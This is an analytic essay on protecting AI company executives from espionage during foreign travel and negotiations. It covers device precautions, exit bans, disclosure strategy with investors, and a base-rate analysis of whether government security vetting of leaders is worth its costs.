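Refusing a gift may insult the host, so the company leader can accept it and pass it to her colleague, who records it and keeps it away from her office until a specialist has examined it. Nobody should plug in a charger or memory stick received as a gift. The company should keep or return any expensive gift so that she doesn't owe the minister a favour.

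Someone should debrief the company leader within a day or two of her return, while she still remembers who asked what. Questions that several people asked her deserve particular attention. The colleague who went with her should have a separate debriefing, because one of them may have noticed something the other missed. She should use a device that stayed at home to change any password she used abroad. Technicians should inspect the loan devices before anyone connects them to the company's network. As early as 2008, the US Department of Commerce required staff to have their BlackBerries checked at least 72 hours before a foreign trip, and again within the first business day after it.

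### Phones on two presidential trips

When President Trump took more than a dozen American technology chief executives to Beijing in May 2026, they followed unusually strict device rules. *Here's How Seriously the US Took Digital Security on President Trump's Trip* (2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that the administration issued temporary phones to the whole delegation, including the chief executives, and allowed only government chargers and power banks. IBTimes UK's *Trump Team Hit With 'Digital Blackout' During Tense China Showdown*, citing Fox News, adds that officials advised people to avoid hotel Wi-Fi and cloud services, and that the delegation held sensitive conversations in person. China denies that it improperly spies on foreign officials.

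Talking in person prevents interception over the phone network, but a microphone in the room can still pick up the conversation. A delegation that wants to keep its fallback position secret should settle it before leaving home.

Reports differ on what happened to the phones on Trump's trip to China. Townhall shared a post claiming that people had left their own devices at home, while the New York Post, as relayed by Newsbeast's *Ο Τραμπ χωρίς το κινητό του στην Κίνα*, reported that those devices were on Air Force One in bags that block radio signals. Before take-off, staff reportedly threw temporary phones, credentials and delegation pins into a bin at the foot of the aircraft steps. Hindustan Times' *Trump's staff was forced to destroy phones before leaving China* says it is unclear whether anyone destroyed the phones first. IBTimes UK reports that the devices were checked for tampering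 after the visit, which would be possible only for those that staff kept.

Throwing a phone away keeps it off the home network, but its owner will never learn whether anyone attacked it. If the phone still worked, whoever emptied the bin could have examined it too.

In November, journalists flying home from another Trump visit to China had to put the phones they had used there into signal-blocking bags, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears*. That is a better model for a company, because the phone can't send anything from inside the bag and a specialist can still inspect it later. It is also more intrusive, and Katz (2026) reported in *Reporters' Phones Confiscated Aboard Air Force One After Trump Leaves China* that the order raised questions about press access.

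On both trips, government staff were there to hand out equipment and enforce the rules. A chief executive who returns to Beijing on her own a month later has to bring her own phones and follow the rules without anyone to enforce them.

### When the host won't let a visitor leave

An exit ban is an order that stops someone from leaving a country, often without an arrest. Fortune (2026) reports that Beijing routinely imposes exit bans on people it may investigate. The most relevant recent case involves Manus, which makes an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with little supervision). Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

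In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. No one had charged them with anything. This account comes from three people who spoke to the Financial Times, as reported in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

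On 27 April the agency announced an order to undo the sale, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. Caixin reported in *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) that Manus became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge. It is unclear whether the two men have since left China.

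*What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get* (Browne, 2026) called them "essentially hostages". Beijing could also put pressure on Manus through its affiliates still registered in China. But Manus had an American owner and its headquarters were in Singapore, so its chief executive may have been the most valuable part of the company that Chinese officials could physically reach.

The founders built their company in China, so their case is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an American chief executive. But China can also impose exit bans on foreign citizens. In July 2025 its foreign ministry confirmed that a Wells Fargo banker, a US citizen, could not leave the country because of a criminal case.

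In early 2025, Chinese officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Timsina (2025) in The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. The officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information and that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In Timsina's account, the Journal compared the second risk to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request. GZERO Media (2025) described the advice as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, not a formal ban.

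This is modest evidence that leaders are prime targets. Officials in a country with a large intelligence service apparently thought that entrepreneurs, as well as researchers, could give away something important on a business trip. They may also have wanted to stop talented people from emigrating.

Loan phones don't protect a leader from an exit ban. To reduce that risk, a company can send somebody else, meet elsewhere or give the government less reason to hold its leader. For example, the board could resolve in advance that she loses her authority to sign agreements if a government stops her from leaving, and name the person who would take over. A government that wanted only her signature would then gain nothing by holding her. But it could still use her to put pressure on the board, which would badly want her back.

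### Asking a Gulf fund for money

In a hypothetical case, a chief executive wants $5 billion from a Gulf state's investment fund, plus land and electricity for a data centre from a ministry of the same government.

The first decision is whether to go at all. On 10 October 2026 a Houthi attack on Riyadh's international airport, the third that week, killed at least 12 people and wounded more than 300, according to Saudi authorities cited in The Standard's *Night Recap* (2026). If the fund has an office in London, meeting there would avoid that danger, as well as a border crossing and hotel under the host government's control.

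If she does go, her most valuable secret may be the lowest valuation she would accept, rather than anything about AI. She hopes to sell shares at a valuation of $100 billion, at which $5 billion buys 5 percent of the company, but she would accept $80 billion, at which it buys 6.25 percent. If the fund learns this, perhaps by overhearing a conversation in a hotel room, and holds out for the lower valuation, it gets another 1.25 percent of the company, worth $1.25 billion at the valuation she wanted.

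| Subject | Carry | Disclose if useful | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | The offer the board has approved | The sum she wants and its purpose | The lowest acceptable valuation; when the money runs out |
| Data centre | A one-page summary of the site requirements | Total power needed and a rough timetable | Rival countries' offers |
| AI models | Published test results and an ordinary customer account | What customers can already do | Unreleased results, release dates, training methods |
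| Security | A short description written for outsiders | Whom the fund's specialists should contact | Current security exceptions and the size of the security team |
| Her own government | Public statements and the text of the export rules | Which approvals the deal needs | What officials have told her privately |

The fund might read everything in the "carry" column, so she should include only what she is willing for it to see. She will still know the lowest valuation while she travels, but she doesn't have to write it down or discuss it with colleagues in the hotel. If the fund makes an unexpected offer, she can say the board will answer next week.

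The University of Aberdeen's *Security When Working Overseas* gives staff a simpler rule, which is to make sure that what they discuss in talks and with academic colleagues is already public. That suits a professor giving a lecture, but no investor will put $5 billion into a company on the basis of public information alone. The chief executive therefore has to reveal some secrets and decide when to do so.

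NPSA and NCSC describe a British engineering company that revealed too much too early. After accepting a takeover by an overseas investor, it signed agreements to provide training and technology in return for part of the price. Two years later the investor had still not completed the deal, citing trouble getting approval from its own government. By then the British company had lost its licence to make military equipment for western countries because of its links to the investor, and it faced administration, a form of insolvency.

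The Gulf fund might likewise ask to send engineers to her laboratory before the deal closes, to "prepare the site". The request may be innocent, and refusing may feel petty with so much money at stake. She can offer to release information in stages, with nothing technical until the money has arrived. She can also cite export law, which is less insulting than saying she doesn't trust the fund, and may well be a real obstacle. NPSA and NCSC point out that the UK's controls can cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so a British executive may need a licence before answering some questions.

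### Travel rules without a clearance

A leader with a security clearance must report private trips and gets a briefing before she goes. The briefing covers foreign intelligence services' interest in people who hold clearances (ClearanceJobs, 2013).

A company can do most of this for a leader who has no security clearance. According to its brochure, the FBI offers business travellers country threat assessments on request. British universities lend staff clean laptops for foreign trips, and the University of Bath's *Keeping information safe when travelling on business to high-risk destinations* sets out what to do before, during and after a trip. A company worth $100 billion can run a similar programme, since universities already do.

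Government rules that require briefings only for certain countries may also miss important negotiations. The US Department of Commerce requires certain staff to have a briefing before they travel to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. No Arab Gulf state is on that list, so an official covered by the rule could fly to Riyadh to discuss a deal worth billions of dollars without a briefing. A company can base its rule on what the leader is going to negotiate as well as on the country.

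Government vetting would give a leader access to classified warnings, for example about a particular middleman or hotel, and would let the government know about her private trips. Both are harder for a company to replicate. Its travel office sees only what it books, so it won't notice if she pays for her own flights to the same city four times in a year. A reporting duty in her contract would help, but the penalty for breaking it would be lighter than for breaking a government rule.

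China has gone much further than briefings and reports by restricting travel itself. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, in The Straits Times, cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies needed official approval to travel abroad. Rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens whom officials think could endanger industrial or technological security. By the end of that month, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives reportedly needed approval too, even for short holidays, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026).

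Keeping executives at home removes the risk that they will leave a laptop in a foreign hotel, but it has serious drawbacks. Bloomberg noted that China's curbs on AI experts' travel could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers may have to choose earlier between staying and leaving for good. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that for talent returning to China "these might be one way journeys". An American rule requiring permission for every trip could have a similar effect on founders, who can start their next company in another country.

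### Why leaders break travel rules

Ordinary travel rules also create immediate problems for the leader. A loan phone lacks her old messages and many of her contacts. IBTimes UK noted that executives on the Beijing trip were much less able to coordinate with colleagues in real time. If a fund improves its offer at dinner and wants an answer by breakfast, she may have no safe way to consult her finance chief in time.

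These precautions can also damage trust. A host who sees an executive bring her own interpreter, decline the Wi-Fi and never let go of her bag may conclude that she thinks he is a spy. The company can reduce this risk by applying the same rules in London and Toronto, so that she can truthfully say she does this everywhere. That won't help much with a minister who wants to talk to her alone. Some deals probably depend on a private conversation, and a company that forbids all such conversations will lose a few of those deals.

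Leaders tend to break travel security rules a little at a time. For example, an executive might use only her loan phone on the first day. On the second, a minister's aide wants to swap messages on an app it doesn't have, so she uses her own phone, which she had brought to call her children. On the third evening, she needs a document that isn't on the loan laptop and asks her assistant to email it. Each step saves an hour and nothing bad seems to happen, and the junior colleague travelling with her doesn't object.

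Jisc's *Cyber-secure international travel*, advice from a British technology body for universities and colleges, asks senior leaders to set an example of vigilance. That is sensible, but a company shouldn't rely on vigilance from a leader who is jet-lagged and close to a deal. The company can remove some of the temptations to be careless. Trump had staff in Washington working Beijing hours during the May trip, according to the New York Post account in Newsbeast, and a company could likewise have a finance chief and a lawyer stay up to answer the leader's questions. It can also give her family the number of her loan phone, so she has one less reason to bring her own.

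The company should use access controls, not the executive's willpower, to enforce the few rules that must not be broken. If the board papers can't be opened from abroad, she can't read them in her hotel, however much she wants to. Her assistant could still get around this by emailing her a copy, so the rule has to apply to him too, and he needs someone senior he can call when she rings at midnight and tells him to send it.

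## How much vetting adds once leaders are protected

Suppose an AI company's leaders already log in with hardware keys, travel with loan laptops and hold sensitive meetings in rooms that specialists have just searched. Government vetting would take up their time and intrude on their privacy, so it is worth having only if it stops something these protections miss.

### The known cases against five measures

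The table separates vetting at appointment from later reporting and briefings, because a leader can have either without the other. "Prevent" means the measure would probably have stopped the loss, "detect" means it would have revealed the problem while it was going on, and "limit" means it would have left less to lose. These are judgements based on public accounts, several of which rest on allegations. Vetting and reporting apply to the people attackers targeted, except in the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took files himself.

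| Case | Vetting at appointment | Later reporting and briefings | Device defences | Travel rules | Room searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Detect, but late |
| Jensen Huang's affair, 2024–26 | Miss | Might detect | Limit | Limit | Miss |
| Ding's uploads at Google, 2022–23 | Miss | Might detect | Miss | Might detect | Miss |
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Miss | Might prevent | Prevent | Miss | Miss |
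| False Anthropic employee, 2026 | Miss | Might detect | Prevent | Miss | Miss |
| Jeff Bezos's phone, 2018 (disputed) | Miss | Might detect | Limit | Miss | Miss |
| DarkHotel's hotel Wi-Fi attacks | Miss | Might prevent | Might prevent | Prevent | Miss |
| Manus founders kept in China, 2026 | Miss | Might prevent | Miss | Might prevent | Miss |

Vetting OpenAI's leaders or making them report their contacts would not have helped, because whoever targeted them allegedly did so through an engineer.

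Vetting the engineer is a somewhat better proposal. He joined OpenAI in July 2025, so his alleged contact with a Saudi royal may have begun early enough for a background investigator to ask about it. But the more suspicious evidence is from 2026. *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that prosecutors cited a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. In 2025 an investigator would have found a Saudi engineer who knew a Saudi royal, which is a weak reason to reject a candidate.

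Monitoring him after he joined might also have missed the preparations. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the questions about building and hiding a recorder came from a chatbot account associated with his wife. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators said this account shared several identifiers with his own. But they were looking for a link after the search team had found the device.

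The search succeeded even though somebody had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and, prosecutors say, set it up not to appear in the television's settings. AP reports that the room had no security camera when the recorder was planted. A camera inside might have identified the culprit sooner, but it would also give spies another device to hack, so a camera outside, pointed at the door, would be safer. Other cameras had filmed the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in September, so the company apparently had useful evidence before anyone had a reason to look at it.

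Vetting at appointment misses the phishing and phone cases because good character doesn't protect a leader from a fake login page. It misses Huang and Ding because their conduct began years after anyone would have checked them. Even a new investigation of Huang in 2024 might have found little, since an investigator who saw the early photographs of him with Alice Huang would have seen a chief executive with a customer. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026), Reuters has verified such photographs from as early as December 2023, but he testified that the affair began in late 2024.

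Later self-reporting could have helped in more of these cases, but it depends on people being honest. Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either of his Chinese start-ups, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* (2024). A travel rule might have caught him if somebody had compared his badge records with where he was working, but probably not if it only required him to declare his trips.

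A company can also investigate a leader's business contacts without investigating the leader. Singapore corporate records cited in AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* show that Megaspeed's revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024, while its assets grew roughly 90-fold. New data centre companies can grow quickly for legitimate reasons, but anyone at Nvidia could have used those records to request a closer look at Megaspeed's executives without knowing about the affair.

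The table shows only misses, which overstates the case against vetting. If officials stop a compromised person from becoming a company's leader, there is no public spy case to include. None of the eight cases involves a leader who was already working for a foreign service when appointed, which is when an initial check should be most useful. Nobody knows how often AI companies appoint such leaders.

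### Americans who spied with a clearance

Research for the US Department of Defense gives a better record of what vetting misses. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. About two-thirds of them (138) held a security clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

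That doesn't mean vetting fails two-thirds of the time. Millions of Americans have held clearances since the Second World War, and very few of them are known to have spied. People with clearances also have more secrets to sell, so they would make up a large share of spies even if vetting worked fairly well. And the database can't include people who would have spied if investigators hadn't turned them away.

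The 62 people without clearances in some ways resemble an AI company leader without access to model weights. Twenty-one of them relied on an accomplice who had access to classified information, and another 21 passed on unclassified information. A chief executive who could not copy a model might likewise ask an engineer to do it, or pass on unclassified plans. A government that vetted only people with direct access would miss both possibilities. This supports including leaders in vetting, though it doesn't show that the vetting would find anything.

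Herbig lists personal troubles that, according to her sources, occurred in the six months before each person first thought of spying, though she does not give the date of that first thought. At least 68 of the 209 had trouble with debt, 20 had begun an extramarital affair, and 19 had separated or divorced. Some people are in more than one group. The information is incomplete and comes mostly from accounts written after the person became a suspect, when journalists were looking for an explanation. There is also no comparison group of people who had the same troubles and did not spy.

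Just over half of those who began spying from 1990 onwards were at least 40 when they started, which suggests that many motives develop during a career. That favours repeated checks over a single one.

Some people, however, had the motive before they were vetted. Kendall Myers and his wife began working for Cuba in 1978, and a Cuban intelligence official told him to look for a job with access to secrets. In 1985 he became a State Department analyst with a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one. Investigators cleared him even though he had been a Cuban agent for about seven years, and he and his wife spied for three decades.

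Reporting duties have failed as well. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance, began an affair in 2011 with a Chinese graduate student he had met at a defence conference. He gave her classified information. He had to disclose his contacts with foreign nationals, and he listed her under a masculine version of her name. He later pleaded guilty. His lawyer said he had acted out of love and had not meant to harm the United States. The case shows that a disclosure form achieves little when the person filling it in wants to hide a relationship.

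### The foreign service's recruits

Most spies in the American record volunteered. Leaders would probably be different, since a foreign intelligence service is more likely to approach a chief executive than she is to approach it. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analysed 148 cases up to 1998 and found that a foreign service had made the first approach in only 29. Vetters had more to look for in that group. About 70 percent of the foreign services' recruits had relatives abroad, compared with 33 percent of the volunteers. Coercion was a motive for 20 percent of the recruits and none of the volunteers.

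But in most cases the foreign relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives were in or from friendly countries. If eight of an AI company's 20 leaders had close family abroad, treating that alone as a warning sign would put all eight under suspicion, though probably all of them would be loyal. It would also make the company less attractive to talented immigrants.

Only 7 percent of recruited spies were intercepted before they could do damage, whereas almost 40 percent of volunteers were caught in the act. A foreign service can train its recruits to avoid detection, while a volunteer may give himself away with his first phone call to an embassy. Because recruits are harder to catch, it is more valuable to stop the recruitment of a leader early, whether by vetting her or by warning her about a new friend.

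*Be Aware*, a security article on Military.com, lists four main ways American authorities detect spies: sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. The list doesn't include background checks, but it covers people who have already started spying, so it is weak evidence about whether checks keep others out. Once a leader has started spying, though, a source in the foreign intelligence service may be more useful for detecting her than another review of her finances.

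### Ten spies among 10,000 people

Screening for something rare produces many false alarms even when the test is fairly good. The standard illustration for spies is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council. Its example has 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports.

| Setting | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
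|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Avoid most false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the polygraph's sensitive setting, investigators would have to look into about 200 loyal employees for every spy it flagged. On the strict setting, they would have to look into only about 20, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The reviewers concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

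A polygraph is only one part of some clearance investigations, so these error rates don't apply to vetting as a whole. A background investigator can check a bank record, for example, while a polygraph examiner has to interpret a change in someone's pulse. The reviewers saw good theoretical reasons to expect combining techniques to work better, but found no serious investigations of whether it did.

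Polygraph questions might be even harder to use on a chief executive. The accuracy studies the reviewers relied on concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and the people tested knew whether they had done what they were asked about. Screening questions are vaguer. An engineer can probably say whether he has ever given source code to an outsider, but a chief executive who negotiates with foreign ministers every month has told them hundreds of things. She may not know whether one of them was a secret, so she could look anxious while telling the truth.

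### Twenty leaders

An AI company would have many fewer false alarms, because it has far fewer leaders than the government has employees. Suppose officials vet 20 leaders, detect half of those who are compromised, and wrongly flag 5 percent of those who are not. These rates are invented, as are the two assumptions about how many leaders are compromised.

| | 1 in 100 compromised | 1 in 10 compromised |
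|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised leaders | 0.2 | 2 |
| Compromised leaders flagged | 0.1 | 1 |
| Compromised leaders missed | 0.1 | 1 |
| Loyal leaders flagged | About 1 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a flagged leader is compromised | About 9 percent | About 53 percent |

If 1 in 100 leaders is compromised, ten companies of this size would together find one compromised leader and flag about ten loyal ones. If 1 in 10 is compromised, a single company would expect to find one, and slightly more than half of all flags would be correct. The check is equally accurate in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how common compromise is.

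No public evidence shows which column is closer to the truth. The Nvidia allegations might raise an estimate a little, but people heard about them because something apparently went wrong, and they don't hear about the hundreds of technology executives with uneventful private lives. The rate also depends on what "compromised" means. Probably few leaders knowingly work for a foreign service, but many more may have a friend who passes on what they say.

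Repeated vetting finds more compromised leaders but can also wrongly flag more loyal ones. If officials vetted a loyal leader every year for five years, with an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging her each time, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because officials who had already resolved a concern, such as a brother in Shanghai, would not need to investigate it again. Continuous vetting should therefore record the concerns officials have resolved as well as look for new ones.

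The table also assumes that someone eventually finds out which flags were right. In the Nvidia case, Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, and CNN reported that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, according to Head Topics. If officials with access to intelligence files can't agree about one woman after months of work, a leader they flag may remain under suspicion indefinitely.

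The National Research Council recommended that, if agencies use polygraphs at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. The same rule would suit leaders, because with only one flag in 11 correct, a board that dismissed everyone officials flagged would mostly be dismissing loyal people.

### Deterrence, disclosure and warnings

Vetting may have benefits even when it flags no one, and a count of flags leaves these out. A leader who knows that investigators will examine her finances may decline a suspiciously generous loan, or end a relationship before it becomes dangerous. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some security violations and encouraged people to admit others, partly because people believed the polygraph worked. If the prospect of vetting stopped a quarter of compromises among the 20 leaders,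 it would prevent 0.05 compromises at the lower rate and 0.5 at the higher one.

Screening can also put unsuitable people off applying for a job, but this would do little about founders, who never applied.

Disclosure can help leaders who are not compromised. Suppose a leader tells officials that she owes money to a foreign bank, and they help her refinance the loan before anyone uses it against her. In the table, she would count as a loyal leader whom officials either left alone or wrongly flagged, although her disclosure may have been the most useful result of the vetting. She will tell them about the debt only if she doesn't expect to lose her clearance for doing so.

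The largest benefit of a clearance may be access to warnings, because officials sometimes know about a spy whom no company could identify. But a clearance doesn't guarantee a warning. Jensen Huang had a clearance, and he says nobody warned him about Alice Huang. A promise to warn cleared leaders within a fixed time would help them more than the clearance itself.

Vetting can also make a company less careful. The National Research Council warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. Similarly, a board might stop asking about a chief executive's trips because the government had approved her. If it also let her skip phone inspections, vetting could leave the company less secure than before.

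### Costs and delays

Anthropic and Meta spend millions of dollars a year on personal security for their leaders, but much of this pays for guards and home security, which would have made little difference in the eight cases. Login keys, loan laptops and a call-back rule cost far less, so a company can afford both to vet a leader and to protect her devices.

A company can start using these measures within days, whereas a clearance takes longer. If the process took six months and a chief executive stayed for five years, she would spend a tenth of her tenure without a clearance. She could still run the company during that time, so the main harm from the delay would be missing classified warnings when she is new and foreign contacts are eager to meet her.

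Wrongly flagging leaders may cost a company more than the investigations do. If each false flag costs $5 million in lawyers' fees, postponed deals and the leader's time, then at the lower rate of compromise in the table, false flags cost about $50 million for every compromised leader whom officials find. Ignoring deterrence and the other benefits, vetting is worthwhile only if finding that leader saves more than $50 million. At the higher rate, it has to save only about $4.5 million.

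Protection could make vetting either less or more useful. It reduces what a compromised leader can give away. Suppose she would cost an unprotected company $80 million, but only $40 million once her papers stay on guarded devices and the engineers keep technical secrets to themselves. Vetting would then stop being worthwhile at the lower rate of compromise but would still be well worth its cost at the higher one. However, a foreign service that could no longer get into her phone might put more effort into befriending her, which would raise the rate of compromise and make vetting more useful.

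Wrongly flagging a leader could cost far more than $5 million if the suspicion leaked. Nvidia's shares fell 10 percent in premarket trading on the day Huang resigned, AP reported. He had admitted an affair, so the fall is a poor guide to how investors would react to an unproven suspicion, but it shows how much one leader can affect a company's share price. Officials would have to keep the names of flagged leaders secret, and the board would need to plan what to tell investors if the names leaked.

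The company may not bear the loss that vetting is meant to prevent. The Information reported that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang facilitated at least $7.5 billion in chip sales to China, according to Head Topics. Nobody has proved this, and Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it illicitly shipped chips there. If it were true, Nvidia would have gained revenue while the US government lost control of its exports. A board that considered only the company's own losses would ignore that harm, which is a good reason for the government to have a say in whether leaders are vetted.

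### Findings that would change the answer

Proof that a leader was already working for a foreign service when appointed would considerably strengthen the case for an initial check, especially if the evidence was in government files that the board could not read. If Nvidia's board found that Megaspeed had received special treatment, that would help the case for later reporting and briefings more than the case for checks at appointment, because the affair began decades after Huang co-founded the company. It would also suggest that a leader's relationships can do more harm than the theft of her documents.

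Vetting would be less valuable if further cases looked like the one at OpenAI, with loyal leaders and an attacker elsewhere in the company, or if company-run reporting worked about as well. Boards could test this by recording how many foreign loans and relationships their leaders disclosed to an outside adviser in a year, and how many others came to light another way. The count would miss anything leaders hid from both the adviser and the public, so finding few undisclosed ties would be only mildly reassuring.

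The value of vetting also depends on how often it wrongly flags loyal leaders. If officials wrongly flagged 15 percent of them instead of 5, the lower rate of compromise in the illustration would produce about 30 false flags for every correct one, and few boards would accept that. Governments could publish, without naming anyone, how often they refuse or revoke senior executives' clearances and how often appeals reverse those decisions.

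The benefit from warnings is the easiest to test. A government could give security clearances to the leaders of a few willing AI companies for two years and count the specific warnings they received that uncleared leaders did not. Even two or three would probably justify the paperwork if one of them named a person a leader was about to have dinner with. If there were none, the companies would know that the clearances were not bringing them the intelligence they wanted.
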